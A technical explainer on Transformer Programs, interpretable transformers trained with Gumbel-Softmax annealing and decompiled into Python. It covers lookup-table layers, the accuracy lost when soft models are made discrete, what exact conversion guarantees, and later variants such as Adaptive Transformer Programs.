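Heads in later layers can add up the outputs of earlier numerical heads, so the values can get large. If all $N$ symbols in an input are the same, the first count is $N$ at each position and the sum of these counts is $N^2$. The values are always whole numbers with a known upper limit. For inputs of up to eight symbols, the limit is 8 for a first count and 64 for a sum of counts.

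This head computes a sum directly. Attention in a standard transformer averages, so computing a sum also requires a feed-forward layer after the attention head, which is how Tracr implements counting. Building the sum into a single head makes counting easier to learn. When Friedman and colleagues removed all numerical variables, token accuracy on counting each symbol's occurrences fell from 100% to 83.2%, while accuracy on sorting and reversal stayed above 99%.

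### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

A feed-forward layer in a Transformer Program reads two variables at the same position and writes one new categorical variable:

$$z=\text{One-hot}\big(\arg\max f_\theta(xW_{\text{in}})\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ consists of gates like those of an attention head and copies out the two variables. The function $f_\theta$ is a small ordinary neural network with one hidden layer and real-valued weights. It scores each of the $k$ possible outputs, and the layer writes the one with the highest score. Two categorical variables have only $k^2$ combinations of values, so after training one can run the network on every combination and record the results in a table. The table has 64 rows for $k=8$ and 1,024 for $k=32$, and it replaces the weights of $f_\theta$.

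Reversal shows how such a table works with attention. The RASP program in the first section found the length by averaging, which a Transformer Program cannot do. Friedman and colleagues wrote a version by hand that uses an end token instead. For "stop", the start token is at position 0, the letters are at positions 1 to 4, and the end token is at position 5. The first head matches every token with the end token and copies the end token's position, 5. A lookup table then subtracts each token's own position from 5, with rows such as (5, 1) → 4 and (5, 2) → 3. The second head uses the result as its query and reads the letter at that position, so position 1 gets the p from position 4 and position 2 gets the o from position 3. The table represents subtraction as a list of 64 cases, and the model has to learn every row that its inputs use.

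A feed-forward layer can also read two numerical variables, and the designer decides beforehand which kind of variable each layer reads. A table for two numerical variables needs a row for each pair of possible numbers. For inputs of up to eight symbols, two first counts need $9^2=81$ rows and two sums of counts need $65^2=4{,}225$. For inputs of up to 16 symbols, two sums of counts need $257^2=66{,}049$ rows.

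In a model trained on the double histogram task, a table of this kind takes the same count as both inputs. The task is to output, at each position, how many different symbols occur exactly as often as the symbol there. For 0112, the answer is 2, 1, 1, 2, since 0 and 2 each occur once and only 1 occurs twice. The table returns category 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and category 0 if it is larger. The numbers 4 and 0 are arbitrary labels. The classifier makes answers of 1 and 2 more likely for category 0, because many different symbols are rarely repeated equally often in a short input.

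Limiting each table to two inputs keeps it small. The best sorting model that Friedman and colleagues found has $k=8$ and three layers, each with four categorical heads, four numerical heads and four feed-forward layers. By the end, its stream holds 26 categorical variables, two from the input and 24 from the modules. A table of all their combinations would have $8^{26}$ rows, or about $3\times 10^{23}$. The stream also holds 13 numerical variables, so its total width is $26\times 8+13=221$.

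### Words as combinations of categories

One-hot encoding works for vocabularies of fewer than about 100 tokens. With 10,000 words, $k$ would have to be 10,000, and every predicate would be a matrix with 100 million entries. For ordinary text, Friedman and colleagues describe each word by several categorical variables and let training choose the values. Four variables with 32 values each take up 128 coordinates and allow more than a million combinations ($32^4$).

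Each of these variables has its own address in the stream, and an attention head reads one at a time, so it can treat all words that share a value the same way. In a model trained on news text, Australia, France, Spain and England are among the words that share one value of one variable. The values have no labels, so a reader has to infer what they mean from the words that share them, and many of these groups have no obvious theme.

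Different words can also get the same code, even though there are enough combinations to give each word its own. In a model that classifies questions, "when" and "date" both have the values 7, 6, 14 and 6, so nothing later in the network can distinguish between them. This may do little harm when sorting questions by the type of answer they need, but it would seriously limit a model that had to write text.

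### The final classifier

The last step turns the variables at each position into an answer. In a talk, Friedman and colleagues described the whole model as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier". The classifier is linear. For each possible answer $y$, it adds up one contribution from every variable:

$$s_y=\sum_{v}C_v[x_v,\,y]+\sum_{n}c_n[y]\,x_n .$$

In the first sum, $x_v$ is the value of categorical variable $v$, and the classifier looks up the weight for that value and the answer being scored. In the second, $x_n$ is a number such as a count, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight. The classifier picks the answer with the highest total. The weights are still real numbers after training, and the sorting model has 221 of them for each possible answer. The only possible answers are those that occur in the training data.

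The answer is therefore the result of a weighted vote, even when one variable already contains it. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, traced such a vote in a model that counts how often each symbol occurs. The input was seven copies of the digit 4, so the correct answer at each position was 7. One numerical head counted seven copies, and another added up the counts at the seven positions to get 49. At the first position, the scores of the two leading answers were as follows:

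| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, equal to 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, equal to 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| **Total** | **54.409** | **67.800** |

The model correctly answers 7 only because of the sum of counts. The weights on the count itself favor 6. Someone reading only the discrete rules would see that the model correctly counts seven copies and might reasonably assume that it outputs this count, but predicting its answer also requires adding up the weights.

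### What was left out of RASP

RASP allows several things that Transformer Programs do not. Friedman and colleagues could have included them but left them out, mainly to keep the programs readable.

In RASP, a query value can match many key values. The predicate "less than", for example, matches a query of 5 with every key below 5, and RASP programs use it for sorting. In a Transformer Program, each query value matches only one key value, which makes such comparisons difficult to express. This restriction is easy to relax by allowing several 1s in each row of the predicate and learning each entry separately. When Friedman and colleagues tried this in informal, preliminary experiments, the models performed about as well as before but were harder to understand. The restriction could reduce performance more on other tasks.

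An extension of RASP also has score-based attention, in which a head gives each matching key a real-valued score and reads from the one with the highest. This is useful for checking brackets, because a head can find the most recent opening bracket at the same nesting depth by matching on depth and using the position as the score. In Transformer Programs, every head has the same built-in preference for the nearest match. With learned scores, a reader would need to know how each query value ranks all the key values. For $k=10$ key values, there are 10 ways to match a query value with a single key value, 1,024 ways to match it with a set of them, and 3,628,800 ways to rank them all. It would also be harder to explain why a head read from a particular position, because the reader would have to check that no other match in the sequence scored higher.

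Numerical variables in RASP can hold any number, but in a Transformer Program they are either the constant 1 or the output of a numerical head. Friedman and colleagues considered letting the model learn its own numerical inputs. But the lookup tables depend on a short, known list of possible inputs, and it might be impossible to write out a table for arbitrary numbers.

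## Training discrete choices with gradients

Friedman and colleagues train the gates and predicates of a Transformer Program by learning a probability for every option and lowering a temperature until the network behaves almost as if each choice were fixed. Accuracy can fall sharply while the temperature is dropping or when they then fix the choices.

### Why a fixed choice gives no gradient

Suppose a gate uses an argmax to choose one of three variables, and the scores are 2.0 for the token, 1.5 for the position and 0.5 for the output of an earlier head. The gate picks the token. Raising the position's score to 1.6 changes neither the choice nor the loss. The loss changes only when the position's score passes 2.0, and then it jumps. *Learned Wyner-Ziv Compressors Recover Binning* (2023), a paper on data compression, states that the derivative of an argmax is zero everywhere except at these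 switching points. The gradient therefore gives no information about which score to raise.

Gradients can train the gate if it picks variables with adjustable probabilities, because the average loss changes smoothly with those probabilities even though each choice is discrete. Suppose the gate picks the three variables with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network's loss would be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. The average loss is 0.65. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first variable, the token, to the second, the position, lowers the average to 0.58, and a smaller shift lowers it by a proportionally smaller amount.

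Calculating this average exactly requires running the network once for every combination of choices. The small in-context learning model from the last section has about $2\times10^{22}$ combinations, so training has to estimate the average from samples.

### A distribution over programs

Each choice gets its own set of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. An attention head that can read $m$ variables has three gates with $m$ scores each, and a predicate with $k$ rows of $k$ scores each. The first head of the in-context learning model has $m=2$ and $k=10$, so it has 106 scores for 13 choices. Let $\Phi$ stand for all the scores in the network and $\theta$ for one complete set of choices, which is a program. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its choices:

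$$p(\theta\mid\Phi)=\prod_c p(\theta_c\mid\Phi_c).$$

Training minimizes the average loss over programs and over the examples in the dataset $\mathcal D$, each with an input $w$ and a correct output $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\Phi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(w,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log p(y\mid w;\theta)\big]\Big]\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{E}_{(w,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log p(y\mid w;\theta_s)\big].$$

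Here $S$ is the number of programs sampled at each training step. Gradient descent adjusts the real-valued weights of the classifier and the feed-forward layers directly.

Because the distribution treats the choices as independent, it cannot divide its probability between two solutions without also giving some to mixtures of them. Suppose a task requires two heads to both read variable A or both read variable B. If each head has a 50% chance of reading A, the heads disagree in half of the sampled programs, and those programs fail. Training therefore has to settle on one solution, which may be a poor one.

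### The Gumbel-Softmax

Sampling a program brings back the original problem, because a sample is a discrete choice. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) independently introduced the same remedy, which moves the randomness into separate noise and then smooths the choice.

For each option $i$, draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution. Then pick the option with the largest $\log\pi_i+g_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its probability. This procedure picks each option with exactly the probability $\pi_i$. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces the argmax in this procedure with a softmax that has a temperature $\tau$:

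$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The resulting weights add up to one. They approach a one-hot vector as $\tau$ approaches 0, and an even mixture as $\tau$ grows. The table shows one draw for the gate with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Token | Position | Earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $\pi$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $\log\pi$ | −0.693 | −1.204 | −1.609 |
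| Random number $u$ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Noise $g$ | 0.087 | 1.031 | −0.476 |
| $\log\pi+g$ | −0.606 | −0.173 | −2.085 |
| **Weights at $\tau=3.0$** | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| **Weights at $\tau=1.0$** | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| **Weights at $\tau=0.01$** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

This draw selects the position, although half of all draws would select the token. At a temperature of 3.0, the head reads a blend of all three variables. At 0.01, it reads almost only the position, and the token's weight is about $2\times10^{-19}$.

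The temperature also affects the gradient. When the score of option $i$ rises slightly, its weight changes at the rate $y_i(1-y_i)/\tau$. For the position, this rate is 0.08 at a temperature of 3.0 and 0.25 at 1.0, but only about $10^{-17}$ at 0.01. Most draws at low temperature therefore provide almost no gradient for training. At 0.01, the rate can reach 25 when two options almost tie, but if the two are equally likely, only about one draw in 40 brings them within 0.05 of each other.

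At low temperatures, most gradients vanish and a few are very large. This explains why Jang and colleagues warn that the gradients have a large variance, while *Learning Discrete Weights Using the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2017) reports that they vanish. The usual compromise is annealing, which starts at a high temperature, where gradients are steady, and ends at a low one, where the network is nearly discrete.

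Friedman and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax for the gates and for each row of the predicates. They also use it for the argmax in hard attention, so during training a position can read from several others at once.

### The 2023 training recipe

For the algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversal, Friedman and colleagues trained each model for 250 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used Adam, a common version of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 512 examples and one sampled program per step ($S=1$). The temperature fell geometrically from 3.0 to 0.01, which means that every step multiplied it by the same factor. After $t$ of $T$ steps it was

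$$\tau_t=3.0\times\left(\frac{0.01}{3.0}\right)^{t/T}.$$

With 16,000 training examples, a run takes about 8,000 steps, and each step lowers the temperature by about 0.07%. The temperature falls below 1.0 after about 48 epochs, reaches 0.17 halfway through the run, and stays below 0.1 for the last 100 epochs.

For each task, they tried eight combinations of layers, heads and feed-forward layers, and trained five models per combination from different random starting points. They kept the model with the best validation accuracy. A run took 5 to 15 minutes on one graphics card. Each published accuracy therefore comes from the best of 40 runs, and a typical run may do much worse.

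It is unclear how much the exact temperature schedule matters. Jang and colleagues found that various schedules worked well in their image models. Lee and colleagues tried lowering the temperature in three cycles, starting from 2.0, on the task of listing symbols from most to least frequent. Average token accuracy was 55.38%, compared with 81.78% for the standard recipe, but they did not separate the schedule's effect from that of the training data.

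### Soft models that depend on mixtures

The soft model is the network with relaxed choices. Fixing every choice at its most probable option gives the hard model, and the extracted program is that model written as code. The soft model can represent everything the hard model can, as well as blends of options, so training may find a solution that no hard model of the same size can reproduce.

Suppose a head's value gate gives the token a weight of 0.6 and the position a weight of 0.4. If the fourth token in the vocabulary appears at the eighth position, the head copies a vector with 0.6 in the fourth entry and 0.4 in the eighth. A later feed-forward layer can recover both the token and the position from this vector, because the larger number always marks the token. Fixing the gate to select only the token leaves a single 1 in the fourth entry, so the network will give wrong answers if later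 layers relied on the position. A hard model would need a second head to carry the same information.

Other fields have the same problem. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the relaxation to chemical reactions, where molecules come in whole numbers. It warns that settings fitted to blended reactions may behave incorrectly in an exact simulation.

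Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that picking the most probable gates can give a circuit that is worse than the best circuit by a fixed amount, even if the soft network is the best possible one and every gate is arbitrarily close to certain. The proof needs more gates as each one gets closer to certain, so it does not show that the problem is common in small networks.

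### How much accuracy is lost

Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a program is extracted from a model trained to add numbers of one or two digits. One model had four layers, each with 24 heads and eight feed-forward layers. At epoch 71 of 500, the soft model's answers were entirely correct in 90.50% of cases, compared with 14.16% for the program extracted from the same checkpoint. The program was scored more leniently, because its score ignored some filler positions that the soft model's score included, so the scoring does not explain the difference. On the standard schedule, the temperature at that point is still about 1.3, high enough for a lot of blending between choices.

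Further training made the model much better suited to extraction, and it finished at 56.12%, still 34 percentage points below the soft peak. The model lost some accuracy even though it had hundreds of epochs to adapt to the falling temperature. The best final score in this study, 69.60%, came from a different seed, which did not have the highest soft peak. Picking the checkpoint or seed with the best soft score is therefore a poor way to get a good program.

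The results for double histogram, where the model counts how many symbols occur equally often, show how much depends on the seed. Lee and colleagues trained five models for 300 epochs on data with a planned mix of small and large counts, and lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. At its peak, every soft model had a sequence accuracy above 99.89%. Four of them then lost accuracy during annealing. The five final programs scored as follows:

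| Seed | Final sequence accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13877 | 32.01% |
| 27983 | 92.10% |
| 47389 | 77.28% |
| 51229 | 96.90% |
| 56543 | 100.00% |

All five had the same architecture, so the last one shows that a network of this size can represent a program that gets the whole test set right. The other four failed because of training, and their failure could not be predicted from their near-perfect soft scores.

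*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order of events in the Discrete Transformer, a successor to Transformer Programs that also uses annealing. The Discrete Transformer learned the task before its structure became fully discrete.

### Straight-through gradients

The gap disappears if the network makes hard choices throughout training. A straight-through estimator computes the output with the one-hot choice and updates the scores with the gradient of the soft choice. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* trains circuits this way, so the network already runs as a discrete circuit during training.

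In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) combined straight-through gradients with Gumbel noise in logic gate networks that classify small color images. Networks trained the ordinary way lost about 3% in accuracy when the gates were fixed. Their method reduced this gap by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. They attribute part of the benefit to the noise, which changes the scores slightly at every step. A network trained this way tends to settle where small changes, including fixing the gates, do little harm. Without the straight-through step, accuracy rose slightly faster but the gap was larger.

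The drawback of the straight-through estimator is that its gradient belongs to a different calculation from the one the network performed. The gradient is therefore biased, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true gradient. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains the bias. The true gradient depends on how much the loss would change if the network switched from one option to another. The straight-through estimator approximates this change from the slope of the loss at the sampled option. Suppose the loss is $x^2$ and the options are $x=0$ and $x=1$. Switching from 0 to 1 changes the loss by 1, but the slope predicts a change of 0 at the first option and 2 at the second. The paper's own method, ReinMax, in effect averages the two slopes, which gives exactly 1.

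Estimators with less bias usually have more variance, meaning their estimates differ more from one sample to the next. An older method, REINFORCE, has no bias and needs only the loss of each sampled choice, but its estimates vary so much that it often fails in practice. ReinMax has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator in a small image model. They designed two versions of ReinMax with less variance, and both trained such models better than the original.

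Combining straight-through gradients with the Gumbel-Softmax adds a temperature to this trade-off. According to Wang and Bui, a low temperature gives low bias and high variance. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) says that bias can remain even as the temperature approaches 0, because the hard output and the soft gradient still differ. Bias can also build up over a long calculation. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), estimates at a temperature of 1.0 varied little, but their average moved further from the true gradient with every simulated time step.

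Removing the gap does not guarantee a better discrete model either. Jang and colleagues trained an image model with 20 ten-way choices and tested every version with hard choices. The version trained on soft samples had a loss of 101.5, compared with 107.8 for the straight-through one. None of these comparisons used Transformer Programs, so it is unclear which method would suit them best.

### Entropy penalties, sparsemax and search

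An entropy penalty keeps the soft model but pushes it toward definite choices. It adds a multiple of the entropy, $-\sum_i\pi_i\log\pi_i$, to the loss. The entropy is 0 when one option has probability 1, and 1.03 when three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When Lee and colleagues tried this on addition, average token accuracy rose from 91.61% to 93.03%. Three seeds improved and two got worse, including the one that had been the best. Lee and colleagues also trained for twice as long and on more data, so the penalty may not have caused the gain.

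Gerlach gives a reason to expect little from such penalties. In circuits that classify images, a gate's entropy barely predicted how much fixing that gate would change the loss. The gradient at the gate's output, multiplied by the change in output that fixing the gate would cause, was a better predictor. Gerlach fixes gates one at a time during training, each when this estimate predicts no harm, so that the rest of the network can adapt.

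Sparsemax replaces softmax and can give an option a weight of exactly zero. It shifts all the scores by the same amount and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the shift so that the remaining weights add up to one. For the three values of $\log\pi$ in the table, it gives weights of 0.76, 0.24 and 0. If the top score leads by at least 1, that option gets all the weight, even without a temperature close to zero. Sparsemax uses no random noise, so it adds no sampling variance. But two options can still share the weight, which leaves a gap when the choice is fixed to a single option, and an option with zero weight gets no gradient to bring it back. A later version of Transformer Programs combines sparsemax with the Gumbel-Softmax.

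It is also possible to make the discrete choices without gradients. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a small change to a complete program and tests the result. It always accepts a change that doesn't increase the error. If the error rises by $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $\exp(-\Delta/T)$. The temperature $T$ falls over time, so the search accepts worse programs more readily early on and can escape from poor solutions. Every candidate is already a discrete program, so no accuracy is lost in converting a soft model into one. However, the search has to find improvements by trial and error, without using a gradient to identify which of the many possible changes would help.

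## Turning the trained model into Python, and what "exact" covers

After training, a script converts a Transformer Program into Python without further learning. In their talk, Friedman and colleagues list three steps: train the constrained network, make its weights discrete, and decompile it. Making the weights discrete can reduce accuracy, as the last section described, but decompiling does not, because the code gives the same answer as the discrete network on every input the network can accept.

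### From weights to code

The script first turns the soft model into the hard model by keeping the most probable option for each choice and using an ordinary argmax for attention.

Each attention head then becomes a function that takes a query value and a key value and returns whether they match. A query variable has only $k$ possible values, so the script goes through them one by one and writes an `if` statement for each. In one program for Dyck-2, a bracket-matching task, the first head compares positions. With clearer names, its function begins like this:

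```
def match(query_pos, key_pos):
    if query_pos in {0, 13}: return key_pos == 12
    if query_pos == 1:       return key_pos == 0
    if query_pos == 2:       return key_pos == 1
```

The remaining lines continue the pattern, so every position after the start matches the one before it. A library function, `select_closest`, uses this rule to find the position to read from, and another, `aggregate`, copies the value at that position. Numerical heads use similar functions.

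Each feed-forward layer becomes a function that contains its lookup table, with an output for every possible pair of inputs.

In the hard model, each value of a categorical variable is a number from 0 to $k-1$. To make the code easier to read, the script traces each variable back to its source and replaces these numbers with names where it can. The head above copies tokens, so its output must be a token, and later code can compare it with `"("` instead of a number. The output of a lookup table has no natural name, so it stays a number.

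The script also shortens the code. It merges query values that match the same key, as with positions 0 and 13 above, and removes branches that no input can reach. In each table, the most common output becomes the default, which needs no condition. If a table reads the same variable twice, the script lists each value once instead of every pair. For a count of up to 8, this reduces 81 rows to 9.

### A circuit for mismatched brackets

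The inputs for Dyck-2 are strings of round and curly brackets. At each position the model must output T if the string so far is balanced, P if it is incomplete but could still become balanced, and F if it contains an error that later brackets cannot repair. For `({})`, the answers are P, P, P, T. Friedman and colleagues found three parts of the program that together detect one kind of error, an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type.

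First, the head shown above copies the previous token to each position. A lookup table then combines this with the current token and writes one of four numbers:

| Previous token | Current `(` | Current `)` | Current `{` | Current `}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 7 | 0 | 7 | **13** |
| `)` | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `{` | 7 | **13** | 7 | 0 |
| `}` | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The number 13 appears only for the two mismatched pairs, `(}` and `{)`. Any pair that includes the start token gets the default, 7.

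In the second layer, another head passes this flag on to later positions. Its query is the position, and its key and value are both the number from the table. Fifteen of the 16 positions match a key of 13, so the script merges them into a single branch. Position 3 matches a key of 4 instead.

The table below follows the circuit through `({)}()` with a causal mask, which Lee and colleagues use for the bracket tasks.

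| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token** | start | `(` | `{` | `)` | `}` | `(` | `)` |
| **First head writes** | start | start | `(` | `{` | `)` | `}` | `(` |
| **Lookup table writes** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second head writes** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| **Correct answer** | | P | P | F | F | F | F |

The mismatch occurs at position 3, and every later position receives the 13. The last two brackets match each other, but the string remains invalid. The second head misses the error at position 3 because it follows a different rule there. The classifier can still detect the error because it also reads the lookup table's output directly.

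The exception for position 3 catches other errors, though it looks like a mistake. The table writes a 4 only when the previous bracket is a closing one. A 4 at position 2 means the string began with a closing bracket, which is always invalid. A 4 at position 3 means the second bracket was a closing one, and the only valid string that produces it is `(){`, so other parts of the program have to distinguish that string from the errors.

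The circuit also fails to detect mismatched brackets that are not next to each other. In `(()}`, the curly bracket is where a round bracket should close the first one, but the neighboring pairs give only 7, 0 and 4. Detecting this error requires other heads and tables.

### How long the programs are

Friedman and colleagues counted the lines in their best program for each algorithmic task, before and after shortening the code:

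| Task | $k$ | Lines before | Lines after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 8 | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | 8 | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 8 | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sorting | 8 | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Most frequent | 8 | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Dyck-1 (one type of bracket) | 16 | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Dyck-2 (two types of bracket) | 16 | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

The counts include the library functions. They also depend on layout, since an automatic formatter limits each line to 88 characters and long lists of table entries run over many lines.

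The bracket programs shrink the most, probably because many of their table entries are for inputs that can never occur. With $k=16$, a table for two categorical variables has 256 entries. But a token in Dyck-1 can only be one of two brackets or a special symbol, so most of the 16 values reserved for it are never used.

Larger networks produce longer programs. In the "most frequent" task, the model outputs the symbols in order of frequency. Friedman and colleagues' best program for this task has a combined total of 36 heads and feed-forward layers. Lee and colleagues trained networks with 96 such parts on the same task, and the two programs they examined had 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including blank lines and comments.

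### What is equal to what

Let $f_{\text{hard}}$ be the hard model, $P$ the extracted program, $\mathcal V$ the vocabulary and $N$ the maximum input length. Conversion is exact if

$$P(w)=f_{\text{hard}}(w)\quad\text{for every input } w \text{ of at most } N \text{ tokens from } \mathcal V.$$

Friedman and colleagues call the program "functionally identical" to the transformer, but it is identical only to the hard model, not the soft one. Lee and colleagues therefore score the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately.

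Checking each part of the network separately is enough to establish this equality, without testing every input. Dyck-2 has more than a billion strings of 15 brackets, but each part has only a few hundred or a few thousand possible inputs, and the script has covered them all. The program and the hard model start with the same variables. If they agree on all variables before a layer, they also agree after it, because the code for each head and table reproduces that part's output in every case. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the classifier, where both use the same weights.

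The program therefore matches the hard model in its intermediate values as well as its answers. If a debugger shows that a head in the program has written 13, the same head in the hard model writes 13 for that input.

The way the network stores positions limits input length. With $k=16$, positions run from 0 to 15, and the hard model has no coordinate for position 16. The Python code may still return a result for values outside the allowed range. In the double histogram program, for example, the lookup table would return 0 for a count of 9, but only because 0 is the default. The script never ran the network on a count of 9, since inputs had at most eight symbols.

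Ordinary transformers, by contrast, can often process inputs longer than those they trained on, though sometimes badly. Huang and colleagues considered extracting programs that match such a transformer only at its training lengths. They point out that these programs could not help explain why the model fails on longer inputs, because the programs no longer match the model at those lengths.

Exactness also doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the program must reproduce any mistake the hard model makes.

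### The file of classifier weights

The Python code computes the variables, but the final choice of answer also depends on the classifier's weights, stored in a separate spreadsheet-like file. Each row stands for one value of a categorical variable or for a whole numerical variable, and each column stands for a possible answer. Lee and colleagues leave this file out of their line counts.

One of their histogram programs shows why a reader needs both files, because it has an error that the Python rules don't reveal. The program should output how often each symbol occurs. Given seven 4s, the code correctly counts seven at every position, but the program outputs 6. The other file's columns run only from 1 to 6, because no training example required a 7.

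Small differences between weights can also matter. In one of the frequency-ranking programs, the two highest totals for a particular answer were 13.771 and 13.766. Rounding them to two decimals for readability would produce a tie at 13.77. An exact copy of the model therefore has to include the real-valued weights at sufficient precision, even though the rest of the program is discrete.

### Exact conversion, imitation and the trivial case

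A program can also imitate a network approximately. One way to get one is to record what the network does on a set of examples and look for simple rules that fit. Zhang and colleagues do this one part at a time in their Discrete Transformer, whose variables are real numbers. They check whether each head nearly always reads from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest value in a window. For each small feed-forward network, they search for a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. They also drop variables with very small output weights.

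One of their tasks is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. With its coefficients rounded to two decimals, the extracted program gives about 0.01 for two 0s, 1.00 for a 0 and a 1, and −0.01 for two 1s. Simplifying the program gives

$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1},$$

which solves the task perfectly. The formula is much easier to understand than hundreds of lines of conditions. But it describes the rule the network approximates, and leaves out the network's small deviations from it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as recovering an abstract program, and contrast it with the "faithful forward decompilation" of Transformer Programs.

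When the extracted program is exact, any error it makes on an allowed input is also an error of the hard model. An error in an approximate program may come from the network or from the fitting, and someone has to run both the program and the network to find out which. Exact code is therefore more useful for finding bugs, even when a fitted formula would be shorter.

Exactness alone is easy to achieve, however. Every neural network already runs as code, typically a short program that multiplies matrices and a large file of numbers. Friedman and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that any transformer with fixed numerical precision can be expressed as a formula in a type of first-order logic. And since Dyck-2 has a finite number of allowed inputs, a table of more than a billion rows could replace the whole model. All of these can be exact, but a reader would learn little from them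 about how the model gets its answers.

Transformer Programs are exact too, but their structure also lets someone write out the complete rule for each head or table separately. The classifier is still a file of numbers, but each number belongs to a named variable and a particular answer. Having all these rules does not guarantee that a person can put them together and understand the whole model.

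## Later designs: blended attention and continuous variables

Two later designs loosen the restrictions on Transformer Programs. Adaptive Transformer Programs keep the categorical variables but let attention heads use learned scores as well as rules. The Discrete Transformer uses real numbers instead, so its code comes from fitting formulas to the network's behavior rather than listing every case. In both designs, the extra freedom makes it harder to guarantee that the code matches the network.

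### From softmax to sparsemax during training

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, kept the Gumbel noise and falling temperature of the 2023 recipe, but gradually replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. If $z_i$ is the learned score of option $i$ and $g_i$ is its noise, the weights are

$$y=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{sparsemax}(\tilde z),\qquad \tilde z_i=\frac{z_i+g_i}{\tau},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau_1-\tau}{\tau_1-\tau_2}.$$

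The transition starts at temperature $\tau_1$ and ends at the lower temperature $\tau_2$. In between, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1.

Take the gate from the section on training, which chooses between the token, the position and an earlier head. In the draw shown there, the noisy scores were −0.606, −0.173 and −2.085. At a temperature of 1.0, the procedure in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) keeps the two highest scores and subtracts (−0.779 − 1)/2 = −0.890 from each, which leaves weights of 0.72 for the position and 0.28 for the token. If the transition runs over the whole range from 3.0 to 0.01, the weights are:

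| | Token | Position | Earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\tau=1.0$ | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax, $\tau=1.0$ | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| **Blend, $\tau=1.0$, $\alpha=0.67$** | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, $\tau=0.4$ | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Sparsemax, $\tau=0.4$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Blend, $\tau=0.4$, $\alpha=0.87$** | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The blend therefore commits to one option much earlier than softmax does. On the usual schedule, the temperature reaches 0.4 after about 88 of the 250 epochs. The softmax part still gives some gradient to options that sparsemax has set to zero, but its share shrinks as the temperature falls.

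An appendix to the paper sets $\alpha$ to 1 above $\tau_1$ and to 0 below $\tau_2$. This is the reverse of what the formula requires, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose which to follow.

### Blending a rule with a score

Friedman and colleagues had left learned scores out of their attention heads to keep the programs readable. Lai-Dang and colleagues combined such scores with the usual matching rule. Their head computes one attention pattern from the rule and another from the score, and a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

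$$A=g\,A_{\text{rule}}+(1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}.$$

A small neural network sets the gate based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the rule's pattern and a reference pattern. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 0.69 if they do not overlap. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the rule is uncertain and intend the gate to rely more on the score in that case.

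The reference pattern makes this interpretation doubtful. It starts as an even spread over all positions and moves toward the rule's choice as the temperature falls. If the rule picks one of eight positions with certainty, its divergence from the even spread at the start of training is 0.50, which would count as high uncertainty, while a rule that spread its attention evenly would get 0. By the end of training, the reference nearly matches the rule's choice, and the divergence is about 0.001 whichever position the rule picks. The gate then receives nearly the same input every time, so it can hardly adapt to individual cases.

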